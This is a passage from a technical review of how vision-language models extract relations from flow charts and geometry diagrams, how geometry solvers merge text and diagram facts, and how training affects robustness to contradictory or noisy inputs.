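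Edge extraction has clearly improved. According to *FlowExtract* (2026), GPT-4V, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro all scored below 30% on edges in a set of 13,858 flow charts. But nodes are still hard to extract from some charts. *EdgeFlow* (2026) tests models on industrial flow charts and gives them an extra image that highlights the outlines. Even with this image, Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 81.2% on nodes.

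### Whether the relations suffice and whether a model can extract them

A model may answer wrongly from extracted relations because no list of relations would have been enough, or because the extractor failed to produce a correct list that would have been. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first problem sufficiency and the second acquisition. To separate them, they gave the same solver the image, relations that a model had extracted from the image, and the source structure as three alternative inputs. If the solver succeeds with the source structure but not with the extracted relations, the notation can hold what the solver needs, and the difficulty is in extracting the relations correctly.

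The study, from September 2026, uses 240 flow charts from the public FlowGen collection, with three questions per chart. Each question is about which nodes point to a given node, which nodes it points to, the relation between two nodes, or the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, extracted the relations and answered the questions with its extended reasoning switched off. During extraction it received the image but not the question, and when it answered from the relations it no longer had the image.

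| Input to the solver | Charts with usable relations | Correct answers out of 720 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | – | 196 | 27.2–28.8 |
| Extracted relations | 196 of 240 | 164 | 22.8 |
| Extracted relations after repair | 238 of 240 | 169 | 23.5 |
| Source structure | all | 627 | 87.1 |

The score for images is a range because 11 responses were missing. The solver scored slightly lower with the extracted relations than with the image, and 64 points lower than with the source structure. A smaller solver, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 21.8% on the same extracted relations, so the low score is not limited to one solver.

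Whether the extracted relations are sufficient depends on the solver and the question. The solver answered only 66.7% of shortest-path questions correctly even when given the source structure, so it would probably still miss about a third of them with perfect extraction. The Inter-GPS solver also missed more than a fifth of its problems when given correct statements.

Extraction also affects token use. The solver used 6,423 tokens per question when given the image and 1,169 when given the source structure. Extracting the relations first brought the total to 7,551 tokens for a single question, but sharing one extraction across three questions reduced it to 3,201 per question.

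### Why repairing invalid output hardly helped

For 44 of the 240 charts, the extractor's output was invalid, often because it hit the 1,024-token limit before finishing. Those charts had no usable relations, and their 132 questions counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues repaired such output by retrying with limits of 2,048 and then 8,192 tokens, then, if necessary, with a format correction and one last attempt. They did not change valid output, even where it was wrong.

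This recovered 42 charts with 126 questions, but the solver answered only 5 of those questions correctly. On the other charts, which had needed no repair, it answered only 28% correctly. Most of the failures therefore came from well-formed output that still led to a wrong answer. In one chart, the first attempt stopped in the middle of a relation and the second finished properly. The node "Collaborative Planning" should have had links to five others, but the second attempt included only two of them and added a false one.

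Repair can work very well when the problem is incomplete output. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 406 flow charts of simple computer programs, asking for a variable's final value. At first, only 111 extractions were valid and accuracy was 27.3%. After repair, all were valid and accuracy was 99.5%, about the same as with the image. However, they added this test after their planned analysis, and the charts were easy for the model in any form.

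### How the gap grows with chart size

On FlowGen, the advantage of the source structure more than doubled from the smallest charts to the largest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Nodes in the chart | Charts | Extracted relations | After repair | Source structure | Gap before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 49 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 94.6 | 38.8 |
| 11–20 | 137 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 85.2 | 65.2 |
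| 21–40 | 54 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 85.2 | 85.2 |

Invalid output explains little of this. Of the 54 largest charts, 19 had valid extractions from the start, and the solver got all 57 questions about them wrong. Repair raised the number of usable charts to 52 and the number of correct answers to 3.

A question about a node's neighbours depends only on the edges at that node, regardless of the chart's size. The decline suggests that edges become harder to read in a crowded drawing, though nodes in larger charts may also have more neighbours to identify. The gap grew similarly with branching, from 39.3 points on charts with none to 84.5 on those with the most. The solver's accuracy from images also fell faster than its accuracy from the source structure, so the difficulty with large charts affects direct reading as well.

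### One wrong edge

To measure the effect of a single error, Zhang and colleagues took the source structure of up to 60 other FlowGen charts and reversed an edge, deleted it or redirected it to another node. They made each type of edit in two versions, one that changed the answer to the question and one elsewhere in the chart that did not. They scored all responses against the original answer. The table gives accuracy in percent after one edit, for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

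| Edit | Questions | 4B, relevant edge | 4B, irrelevant edge | 27B, relevant edge | 27B, irrelevant edge | 122B, relevant edge | 122B, irrelevant edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 172 | 5.2 | 78.5 | 4.7 | 93.6 | 3.5 | 92.4 |
| Deleted | 148 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| Redirected | 148 | 0.7 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 93.2 |

The near-zero scores are expected. The relevant edits changed the answer by design, and the solver had no image to check against, so a solver that reasons correctly from the text should never give the original answer. The scores confirm that these models rely on the relations they receive. The results for irrelevant edits are more informative, since the largest solver scored 91% or above even with two of them.

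A measure that averages over all relations doesn't account for which ones the question depends on. If a parser gets 19 of a chart's 20 edges right, its accuracy is 95% whichever edge it missed. Depending on the question, that error may not affect the answer at all or may make it almost certainly wrong. Two of the study's extractions had an edge F1 of 66.7%. In one, the parser missed an arrow leaving the node the question was about, and the solver left out one of that node's two neighbours. In the other, the errors were elsewhere and the solver answered correctly.

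The natural errors are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues used the quality of each valid extraction to predict whether the solver would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always predicting the average success rate would score about 0.20. Predictions based on whether the whole graph was exactly right scored 0.141, and those based on whether the part relevant to the question was exactly right scored 0.115. But limiting F1 to the relevant part brought no clear improvement. The solver seems to need every relevant relation, and an average over those relations can be high even when one is missing.

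For the triangle problem, a useful evaluation of a parser would therefore measure how often it extracts both lengths and the right angle correctly. The share of diagrams parsed without any error is a conservative substitute. It is too strict for any one question, since it counts errors in relations the question may not need, but it still counts a diagram as wrong if nine relations are correct and the right angle is misplaced.

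### What the 64-point gap includes

Part of the gap comes from a label in the source file that the images don't seem to show. Zhang and colleagues found that the generic label "connectedTo" was the answer to 124 of the 205 questions about the relation between two nodes. In spot checks, the images showed plain, unlabelled links. The solver answered 123 of the 124 questions correctly from the source structure and none from the image or the extracted relations. Without these questions, accuracy would be about 85% with the source structure, 28% with extracted relations and 33% to 35% with images. The gap would shrink from 64 points to 57, so most of it doesn't depend on these labels.

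The effects of other hidden conventions are harder to subtract. The source can record a node drawn inside a box as "partOf" that box, even though no arrow shows that relation. It also has "Third_Party" in a name where the extraction has "Third-Party", and the grader treats the two as different. These mismatches favour the source structure, but nobody has counted how many answers they affect.

The two lists of relations also had different formats. The source list used node names directly, while the extracted list described edges by node identifier, so the solver had to look up that "node_4" meant "Underwriting". The comparison therefore mixes the effect of extraction errors with that of the extra lookup. The 99.5% on program flow charts shows that the extracted format is usable, but the questions there were different. A fair test would put both lists in the same format.

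Qwen3.5 models did all the extracting and solving. GPT-5.6 extracts edges much better than the open models tested on Knossos, so a stronger extractor could well narrow the gap. The comparison still has to be run on the leading models of late 2026.

The source structure showed no clear advantage on a second dataset, QZhou, which consists of Chinese flow charts with their own questions. Zhang and colleagues used 200 charts and 600 questions. The solver scored 69.8% with the image, 67.7% with the source structure and 71.0% with extracted relations. Bad source files are an unlikely explanation, because reviewers compared 30 suspicious charts with their source files and found no important mismatch in the 29 they could judge. Half of the questions concerned the chart as a whole, such as how many nodes it has, and the solver had only 512 tokens for each answer, compared with 8,192 on FlowGen. Working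 through a long list of relations may have taken more tokens than that.

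## Whether answers based on extracted relations are more robust

A system that extracts relations from both the text and the diagram produces two lists and needs a rule for merging them. The rule matters mainly when the lists disagree. In the contradictory triangle problem, where the right angle is at D in the diagram but at B in the text, the rule determines whether the system answers 3, answers √41 or reports the conflict. Recent geometry systems use quite different rules.

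### Using the diagram to complete the text

Geometry texts often refer to things without naming them. *Pi-GPS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rectangle inscribed in a circle, where the reader has to find the rectangle's corners in the figure. Its text parser matches fixed patterns and writes this as InscribedIn(Rectangle($),Circle($)), with a $ for each missing name. PGDPNet, the trained diagram parser from 2022, separately lists the points, lines, circles and relations in the figure.

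A vision-language model then replaces each $ with named points from the diagram. A program checks that every named point is in the diagram parser's list, that the corners of each shape form a closed outline in the right order, and that their coordinates fit the kind of shape named. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Finally, OpenAI's o3-mini proposes an order for applying theorems, and a symbolic solver applies them.

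The checks improved accuracy more than the replacements did. On Geometry3K without answer options, the system solved 63.2% of the problems without this step. Adding the vision-language model with a general prompt gave 62.4%, and prompts written for each kind of gap gave 64.2%. Adding the checks as well raised accuracy to 70.6%. However, one of the checks could give a wrong result on a figure that isn't drawn to scale, because a square drawn as an oblong would have the wrong coordinates.

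This rule applies only where the text parser leaves a $. A false statement that names all its points has no $ to fill, so the diagram is not used to correct it.

### Using the diagram to correct the text

*BiNSGPS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) also uses PGDPNet for the diagram but has a vision-language model read the text. The model then merges the lists extracted from the diagram and the text. It is instructed to prefer the diagram parser's basic facts, which are the points, lines and circles, and positions such as "D lies on BC", and to correct the text's relations to match them.

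A symbolic solver then works through its theorems and stops if it finds a conflict. The vision-language model, now acting as an adviser, receives the diagram, the text and the conflicting list. It must treat the basic facts as true and may only change or delete relations. If the solver runs out of applicable theorems instead, the adviser may suggest a new fact. After three rounds without a solution, the vision-language model answers directly.

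In one example, the problem asks for the area of a rhombus. The system first listed the corners as A, B, C and D, but B is the point where the diagonals cross. The solver reported an error, the adviser changed the corners to A, E, D and C, and the solver then got the correct area, ½ × 24 × 14 = 168. The printed text was correct, but the system made a mistake when translating it into relations. The correction step is mainly meant to repair this kind of error.

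The table shows how much each of the adviser's two tasks contributes. Accuracy is in percent and was measured without answer options. PGPS9K is a set of 9,022 textbook problems.

| Version of BiNSGPS | Geometry3K | PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| Adviser only corrects relations | 80.4 | 75.6 |
| Adviser only suggests new facts | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Adviser does both | 90.5 | 90.1 |

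Corrections helped on both benchmarks, but on PGPS9K they helped only half as much as suggestions did. The gain from using both is larger than the sum of their separate gains, presumably because some problems need a correction before a suggestion is useful. Across both test sets, the adviser helped solve 283 more problems, only 35 of them through direct answers after the third round.

The choice to trust the diagram is based on PGDPNet's accuracy on clean textbook figures. PGDPNet did much worse on the varied figures in *Geoparsing*, and with figures like those, the adviser could change accurate text to match a misread diagram.

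### Letting the text overrule the diagram

Dai and colleagues use the opposite rule. They point out that the diagram in a geometry problem is often just a sketch, so the relations a parser extracts from it can be irrelevant or misleading. Their system uses the text to filter and refine these relations. For example, if the text says that ABCD is a rectangle, the system adds the parallel and perpendicular relations between its sides, even if the drawing is too rough to show them.

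The answer comes from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that takes no images. It receives the original text, the extracted relations, the pixel coordinates of the points and some angle facts that a theorem program has derived. The prompt tells it to use the diagram's relations only if the text isn't enough to reconstruct the figure, and to follow the text if the two conflict.

This rule fits the convention that a geometry figure need not be to scale. But the prompt doesn't distinguish appearance from marks and labels, so the rule discards a right-angle mark as well as a corner that merely looks square.

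Dai and colleagues tested the system on problems from Chinese middle-school examinations. The first two columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the third gives the percentage of available marks.

| System | Older set (89 problems) | Newer set (83 problems) | 2025 examinations (105 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 88.39 | 67.87 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 with relations and derived facts | 92.13 | 74.30 | 88.4 |
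| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text and image | 94.38 | 73.49 | 87.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved most of these problems from the text alone, so the text must usually be close to complete. With the added information, it solved about three more problems on the older set and five more on the newer one. Some of that gain may come from the derived facts rather than the relations, because the comparison adds both at once. The differences from Gemini 2.5 Pro were two problems on the older set and less than one on the newer.

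The researchers also removed problems whose text and diagram didn't match. This makes sense for an ordinary benchmark, but it excludes the problems where the precedence rule would have made a difference.

### The contradictory triangle under each rule

Suppose a system has extracted both right angles correctly. Angles ADB and ABD then add up to 180°, which leaves 0° for the angle at A, so the relations can't all be true of a triangle. A solver that applies the angle-sum theorem can detect the contradiction without identifying which source is wrong.

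*AutoGPS*, by Ping, Luo and colleagues (2025), includes such a check. Before solving a problem, its symbolic program tests whether the relations are consistent and complete. It would reject a list that makes A, B and C the corners of a triangle and also puts them on one line. The program sends an error message to the vision-language model, which revises the list. If the list is still inconsistent after a set number of attempts, the system marks the problem as unsolvable. Wang and colleagues object that this check happens only once, so a contradiction that emerges during the deduction can't trigger a revision. BiNSGPS can still make corrections at that stage.

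The next table gives each system's likely result on the triangle, based on its published procedure. Nobody appears to have tested the systems on a problem like this.

| System | What happens to the two right angles | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-GPS | The text has no gap to fill, so both reach the solver | 3 or √41, depending on which theorem the solver applies first |
| AutoGPS | The check rejects the list and the model revises it | 3, √41 or "unsolvable" |
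| BiNSGPS | The adviser changes or deletes a relation | 3 or √41 |
| Dai and colleagues | The prompt tells the language model to follow the text | √41 |

BiNSGPS corrects text by the diagram, but this rule may not lead it to answer 3, because the basic facts it treats as true don't seem to include right-angle marks. The text and diagram agree on the triangle's points and lines, so those facts don't favour either right angle, and the adviser has to decide by looking at the problem again. The rule would help if the text put D on side AC while the diagram showed it on BC, because they would then disagree about a point's position.

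The order of the solver's steps could matter too. Pythagoras' theorem gives a value for AD from either right angle, so a solver that stops once it has the requested length might return 3 or √41 without calculating the angle at A.

AutoGPS is the only one of the four designed to stop without an answer when the relations conflict. This is closer to reporting the contradiction, but the message "unsolvable" doesn't show a student where the problem is, and a misread diagram can produce the same message. BiNSGPS always returns an answer. If its adviser deletes one of the right angles, the solver will produce a valid proof from the remaining relations, and nothing in that proof will show that a statement is missing. Both systems treat a conflict as a reading error to fix, which is sensible when the problem is correctly stated but would hide a real misprint.

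Answer options would make the result even harder to interpret. When BiNSGPS gets an answer that matches none of the options, it shows the options to the adviser and tries again. If the options included 3 but not √41, the system could reach 3 without rating the diagram as more reliable. Contradictory problems should therefore be given without options.

### False statements that pass the check

The consistency check can only compare relations the system has extracted. If the parser misses the small square at D, the list contains AB = 5, BD = 4 and a right angle at B. These are consistent, so the solver calculates AD = √41 and can prove it. All four systems would give this answer, whatever their merging rule. This is a realistic risk, because marked relations such as right angles were among the hardest for the general models in *Geoparsing*.

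Perfect extraction wouldn't catch every false statement either. For example, a diagram might label AB = 5 and mark the right angle at D but leave BD unlabelled, while the text misprints BD = 4 as BD = 3. The solver then gets AD = 4 instead of 3. Both versions give a valid triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, so no check of these relations can detect the misprint.

The notation can also hide a real contradiction. If the text and the diagram put three points in different orders along a line, a formal language that records only that the points are on one line can't express the disagreement. Dai and colleagues' ordered notation could, although their precedence rule would still favour the text.

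In one of BiNSGPS's published failures, a problem about a parallelogram, the adviser assigned values to the wrong parts of the figure. The solver still accepted the revised relations and calculated w = 5, which happened to be correct. With other numbers, the same misreading could have produced a wrong answer with an equally tidy proof.

### Gains on sound problems

On ordinary problems, systems that combine extracted relations with a symbolic solver are much more accurate than the vision-language models they use are alone. The table compares each model alone with the same model inside a system, using results from Ping and colleagues for AutoGPS and from Wang and colleagues for BiNSGPS. Accuracy is in percent, on problems given without answer options.

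| System and model | Geometry3K, model alone | Geometry3K, system | PGPS9K, model alone | PGPS9K, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPS with GPT-4o | 46.3 | 75.4 | 37.2 | 75.3 |
| AutoGPS with Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.9 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 70.7 |
| AutoGPS with InternVL3-78B | 57.4 | 70.2 | 48.9 | 72.3 |
| BiNSGPS with Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59.8 | 90.5 | 58.4 | 90.1 |

The gains range from 13 to 38 points and appear on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks aren't independent, because 2,891 PGPS9K problems come from Geometry3K. On the geometry part of MathVista, BiNSGPS scored 92.9, while DreamPRM, which uses a trained model to evaluate reasoning steps, scored 95.7.

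The size of the gain also depends on how researchers test the model on its own. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o alone solved 34.8% of Geometry3K, 11.5 points below the figure in the table. Such a large difference for the same model and benchmark probably comes from prompting or grading.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the solver rather than from the relations themselves. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the parsed relations and had it solve the problems itself, its accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, to 36.5%. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 66.4% of the problems from relations prepared in the same way, but only 61.4% when the gaps in the text were left unfilled. Complete relations therefore help, but only if the solver or model can reason well from them.

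The comparison with stronger models is less one-sided. GPT-5.2 alone solved 77.9% of Geometry3K, slightly more than AutoGPS with GPT-4o, and 72.5% of PGPS9K, slightly less than AutoGPS. BiNSGPS clearly beat GPT-5.2 on both, but no one has published a result for BiNSGPS with GPT-5.2 as its adviser. None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026.

None of these results show that the relation-based systems are more robust. For example, a model alone might fall from 60% on sound problems to 50% on contradictory versions of them, while a relation-based system falls from 90% to 60%. The system still gets more answers right, but its accuracy drops three times as much. To measure robustness, researchers need to test the model and the system on both kinds of problem.

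### The same model with an image, a description or both

Comparing whole systems mixes the effects of the extracted relations, the solver and the extra attempts. A simpler test is to give one model the same questions with the image, with a description of it, and with both.

Song, Wang and Song (2026) did this in November 2026 with four small open models, in *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* Their dataset, MathYN, has 169 questions about mathematical images and a negated version of each, or 338 in total. Each model wrote its own description of every image, then answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent. Answering "yes" to everything would score 50%.

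| Model | Direct: image | Direct: description | Direct: both | Reasoning: image | Reasoning: description | Reasoning: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.34 | 63.61 | 68.34 | 70.71 | 71.89 | 73.08 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 59.17 | 54.14 | 57.10 | 55.62 | 55.03 | 55.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.51 | 68.93 | 71.89 | 81.66 | 74.26 | 75.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.18 | 74.85 | 78.70 | 81.36 | 82.25 | 83.14 |

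Adding a description didn't help any of the models when they answered directly. With reasoning, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 6.2 points (21 questions) and raised Qwen3.5-9B's by 1.8 points (six questions). The gain for Qwen3.5-9B looks a little more convincing if a model must answer both versions of a question correctly. By that measure, its score rose from 74.56% to 79.29%, while Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 73.96% to 65.68%.

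Song and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes invented details and sometimes left out necessary ones. An invented detail makes the description contradict the image, even though the original problem was sound. Given both the description and the image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored within 1.2 points of its result from the description alone and well below its result from the image. It may well have followed its own false descriptions, but confirming that would require a count of the individual answers.

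Which model writes the description also seems to matter. In *ChitraMiti*, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct benefited from descriptions written by a different model. A better model can supply facts that a weaker one would miss and so could not include in its own description.

In *Graph-to-Vision*, Ai, Li and colleagues (2025) report that adding relations to images of graphs and flow charts had almost no effect. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 questions that each require two or more diagrams. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they used the diagrams' structure.

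| Input to Qwen3.5-27B | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Images | 4.08 |
| Images and a list of nodes and edges | 4.07 |
| List of nodes and edges, no images | 3.72 |
| All the words in the figures, no images | 3.71 |
| Question only | 1.51 |

Ai and colleagues ran the same test twice to estimate how much grades vary by chance and decided not to interpret differences below 0.10. By that standard, adding the list to the images neither helped nor hurt, but replacing the images with the list lowered the grade.

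The paper attributes the lower grade to the missing visual information, since the node-and-edge list scored no better than a plain transcription of the words. But that result also raises doubts about how well the questions test structure. If a model does equally well without a list of edges, many answers may depend mostly on the labels. Asking which nodes point to a particular node would be a stronger test, and the flow-chart study described earlier found that correct relations helped greatly on such questions.

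The comparison most favourable to extracted relations comes from *GeometryZero*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to solve geometry problems from text and another to solve them from images. The text model received each diagram as drawing code or formal statements. The scores are percentages based on the best of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Text model | Image model |
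|---|---|---|
| GeomVerse | 18.23 | 15.84 |
| Geometry3K | 78.81 | 74.68 |
| MathVista | 87.15 | 83.64 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.69 | 37.19 |
| Average | 57.47 | 52.84 |

The text model did better on all four benchmarks. The researchers suggest that formal language is more precise and easier to reason with than an image. However, the two models started from different base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the text model was already 5.6 points ahead before this training. Drawing code can also include exact coordinates, which may let a model calculate a length that the picture shows only roughly. Most importantly, these descriptions closely match the diagrams, so the results show how a model performs with good relations, without the errors a parser would introduce.

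An early experiment by Lu and colleagues had a similar result. A small neural network scored 26.7% on Geometry3K when given the printed text and the picture, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 35.3% when the annotators' correct relations replaced the picture, and 35.9% when they replaced the text as well. Even with accurate relations, the network got most problems wrong.

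In *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, Bhattacharya (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the model. The task used photographs instead of diagrams, and models had to match them with captions that use the same words in a different order. Relations extracted from the captions raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score from 62.8 to 66.0, but weaker models gained almost nothing or did worse.

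### Tests with contradictory or noisy problems

No published experiment appears to measure how relation-based geometry systems perform on a set of problems with planted contradictions or noise. The closest evidence is two worked examples that Ping and colleagues give to support their claim that AutoGPS has "exceptional resilience against inconsistent problem statements". In the first, the system finds the correct answer even though none of the answer options is right. In the second, it detects that one leg of a right triangle would be 19 + 27 = 46 long, which is longer than the hypotenuse of 41.

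These examples show that the solver can detect such errors, but not how often it would. The second contradiction follows from numbers the system had already extracted correctly. A test set would also include problems where the parser misses a mark, and valid problems that the system might wrongly reject.

*Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) does not include such a test, although the name of its "cross-modal mismatch" category may suggest one. The paper sorts problems by whether the text names all the points in the diagram, and this category holds the remaining cases, such as texts that refer to a region only the diagram can identify. These texts are vague or incomplete rather than false. When a formal version of a problem fails, the system repairs only the formal statements and leaves the original text and image unchanged, so it also treats the original problem as sound.

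In theory, symbolic solvers should resist some kinds of noise, because a true but irrelevant fact can't make a valid proof invalid. In the figure with three touching circles, where an added note marks an unrelated 30° angle, a solver with the correct relations would still get an area of 6. It wouldn't use the 30° in the triangle unless the parser had attached it to the wrong angle. The sentence about 12 rose bushes should be just as harmless, because the formal language can't express it.

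Other kinds of noise could cause more errors in these systems than in a model that reads the problem directly. Pi-GPS and AutoGPS parse the text by matching patterns, and a misspelling such as "traingle" may not match any of them. Lu and colleagues report 97% accuracy for their pattern-based text parser, but they measured it on ordinary problem texts, and Zhao and colleagues say that theirs still has trouble with some variations in wording. BiNSGPS uses a vision-language model to read the text, so it should tolerate typing errors better. However, none of these solvers can restore the right-angle mark if blur hides it.

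In a separate part of their study, Ai and colleagues added irrelevant diagrams to the input, which lowered Qwen3.5-27B's average grade by between 0.11 and 0.48. The loss was largest when they mixed several irrelevant diagrams in among the relevant ones. They tested lists of the relevant diagrams' nodes and edges only when the input had no irrelevant diagrams. Testing the lists with irrelevant diagrams present would show whether they help a model ignore distractions.

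A fair test on contradictions would give the same model the original and altered versions of each problem, once with the image and once with extracted relations. It would also need a condition that supplies the source structure. If the system still accepted the false text in that condition, the merging rule or the solver would be at fault, not only the parser.

The problems would also have to be ones the model hadn't seen in training. Dai and colleagues show three MathVista problems for which they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro faulty parser output and no image. In one, the parser had assigned 35° to the wrong angle, but Gemini stated the correct angle as if it had seen the figure. In another, the output omitted a 135° angle, but Gemini used it anyway. Dai and colleagues suspect that these problems were in Gemini's training data. In a robustness test, such answers would look like recovery from false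 relations even if the model had only memorized the original diagram.

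## Training models to withstand contradictory or noisy inputs

Training changes the model itself, whereas a prompt that tells it to focus on the image or look for errors works only while the prompt is there. Deng and colleagues trained and tested two models on false text. Popordanoska and colleagues took a similar approach with contradictory captions, to teach a model to report conflicts. The other methods below train models on sound problems, and their main tests use problems whose correct answer never depends on choosing between text and diagram. These methods may still help with contradictions, but that is a guess. All of these experiments use fairly small open models because outside researchers can't retrain closed ones.

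### Fine-tuning on false text

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in a set of examples. Deng and colleagues used just 1,000 examples, split equally among five kinds. Four kinds pair a question with a photograph, along with either no other text, an accurate description, a false description or an irrelevant passage. The fifth kind has text only.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this training. Both scores use the original test's answer key, which follows the image.

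| Model and test | No added text | Accurate text | Irrelevant text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, photographs | 79.45 → 77.48 | 92.32 → 87.56 | 79.43 → 77.32 | 28.69 → 71.25 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, documents | 53.6 → 52.2 | 90.8 → 75.5 | 52.4 → 50.2 | 10.0 → 42.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, MathVista | 35.8 → 35.3 | 74.8 → 68.7 | 28.4 → 32.7 | 19.7 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs | 85.51 → 84.18 | 92.76 → 87.01 | 83.70 → 84.00 | 50.79 → 82.72 |
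| Qwen2-VL-7B, documents | 90.5 → 90.3 | 95.1 → 93.1 | 89.9 → 89.5 | 57.5 → 84.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MathVista | 55.4 → 58.5 | 77.8 → 74.0 | 54.9 → 57.2 | 28.9 → 40.3 |

False text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on photographs by 51 points before training and by 6 afterwards. On documents, which the model had not trained on, the drop shrank from 44 points to 9. On MathVista it shrank only from 16 points to 12. Qwen2-VL-7B shows the same pattern. After training, false text still lowered its score by 18 points on MathVista, and by 6 or less on the other two tests.

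LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average over the three text conditions on MathVista rose only from 41.03% to 41.63%. It gained about four points each with false and irrelevant text but lost six with accurate text. Its text preference ratio with false text fell from 84% to 64%, so it followed false text less often. But it then had to solve the problem from the image, which it could do for only about a third of these problems.

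Deng and colleagues attribute the weak result to the differences between everyday photographs and mathematical images. This explanation is plausible, and training on false descriptions of diagrams would be the obvious way to test it, but they took all their training images from the photograph set.

The training also made the models less likely to use correct text. The clearest case is LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose accuracy on documents paired with correct text fell by 15 points. A student who adds a correct explanation to a blurry worksheet would be worse off with the fine-tuned model.

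Text-only examples limit this side effect. Deng and colleagues varied the mixture while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and found that without text-only data a model may reject text indiscriminately. This is probably because only the text-only examples require the model to use the text. In the other four kinds, the photograph is enough to answer the question, so a model could get every one right by ignoring the added text. With more training examples overall, reliance on false text fell from 58% to 25%, while reliance on accurate text stayed fairly steady.

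### A theory of why models favour text

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they learn from so much more of it. Their argument starts with N text-only training examples and M examples that combine text and images. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over all N + M examples, where the loss measures how wrong an answer is. They then prove upper limits on the expected loss for new examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, these are:

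- loss on text-only data ≤ A₁ + M/(N + M) × E + S
- loss on text-and-image data ≤ A₂ + N/(N + M) × E + S

A₁ and A₂ are the lowest losses that any allowed parameters can reach on each kind of data. E is the largest gap between the two expected losses under any allowed parameters. S covers the error from having a finite number of examples and shrinks as N + M grows.

If there is nine times as much text-only data as text with images, the limit for text includes 0.1E and the limit for text with images includes 0.9E. Training may then leave the model worse at handling images than text, and Deng and colleagues argue that this could make it favour text.

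The proof assumes that the examples of each kind are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the model's weights and loss are bounded, and that neither the loss nor the network's activation function changes too steeply. It also treats the model as outputting a single number instead of a sequence of words. These simplifications are common in learning theory and aren't the main weakness here.

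A bigger problem is that the theorem compares upper limits on losses, and a higher limit doesn't mean a higher loss. E is also a worst case over all allowed parameters, including settings that handle text well and images very poorly, so it could be close to the maximum possible loss, which would make the second limit almost uninformative. The theorem also assumes one pool of data, while many vision-language models learn from text first and images later.

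The theorem also has no term for inputs that disagree, so it can't predict which one a model will follow. Training otherwise identical models on different ratios of text to images, then measuring their text preference ratios, would test the idea directly.

### How training affects answers on altered diagrams

Noise in the diagram is easier to study, because researchers can compare released models before and after training. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did this in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, using MATHLENS, a set of 926 geometry problems. They used a formal list of each problem's facts to redraw its diagram with alterations that don't change the answer. Three alterations add irrelevant content (extra lines, extra shapes or a second diagram). The other three flip the figure, rotate it or rename its points.

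All the models in the table are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some teams used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to problems with images. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. Some used both methods, one after the other. Accuracy is in percent, and the third and fourth columns are averages of three published scores. Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to two versions of one problem.

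| Model and training | Textbook diagram | Redrawn | Irrelevant content added | Flipped, rotated or renamed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no further training | 34.7 | 33.2 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| VL-Rethinker, reinforcement | 37.6 | 35.7 | 30.5 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| R1-ShareVL, reinforcement | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 34.8 | 41.3 |
| R1-Onevision, supervised | 35.4 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 24.0 |
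| R1-Onevision, supervised then reinforcement | 33.0 | 32.0 | 25.6 | 32.3 | 28.5 |
| Vision-R1, supervised | 34.3 | 26.8 | 20.5 | 26.3 | 21.1 |
| Vision-R1, supervised then reinforcement | 44.5 | 36.0 | 31.7 | 36.2 | 39.4 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more consistent, while supervised fine-tuning on images makes them less consistent, probably through overfitting. The scores partly support this. Both supervised models did about as well as the original model on textbook diagrams but clearly worse on redrawn versions of the same diagrams, apparently because they had come to depend on how familiar figures look.

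Supervised fine-tuning didn't make the models more sensitive to irrelevant content, though. With added content, the original model scored 6.2 points lower than it did on the redrawn figure, and the two supervised models scored 5.4 and 6.3 points lower. R1-ShareVL dropped only 2.9 points, which is the best evidence in the table that reinforcement learning helps with noise, but R1-Onevision dropped 6.4 points even after reinforcement learning.

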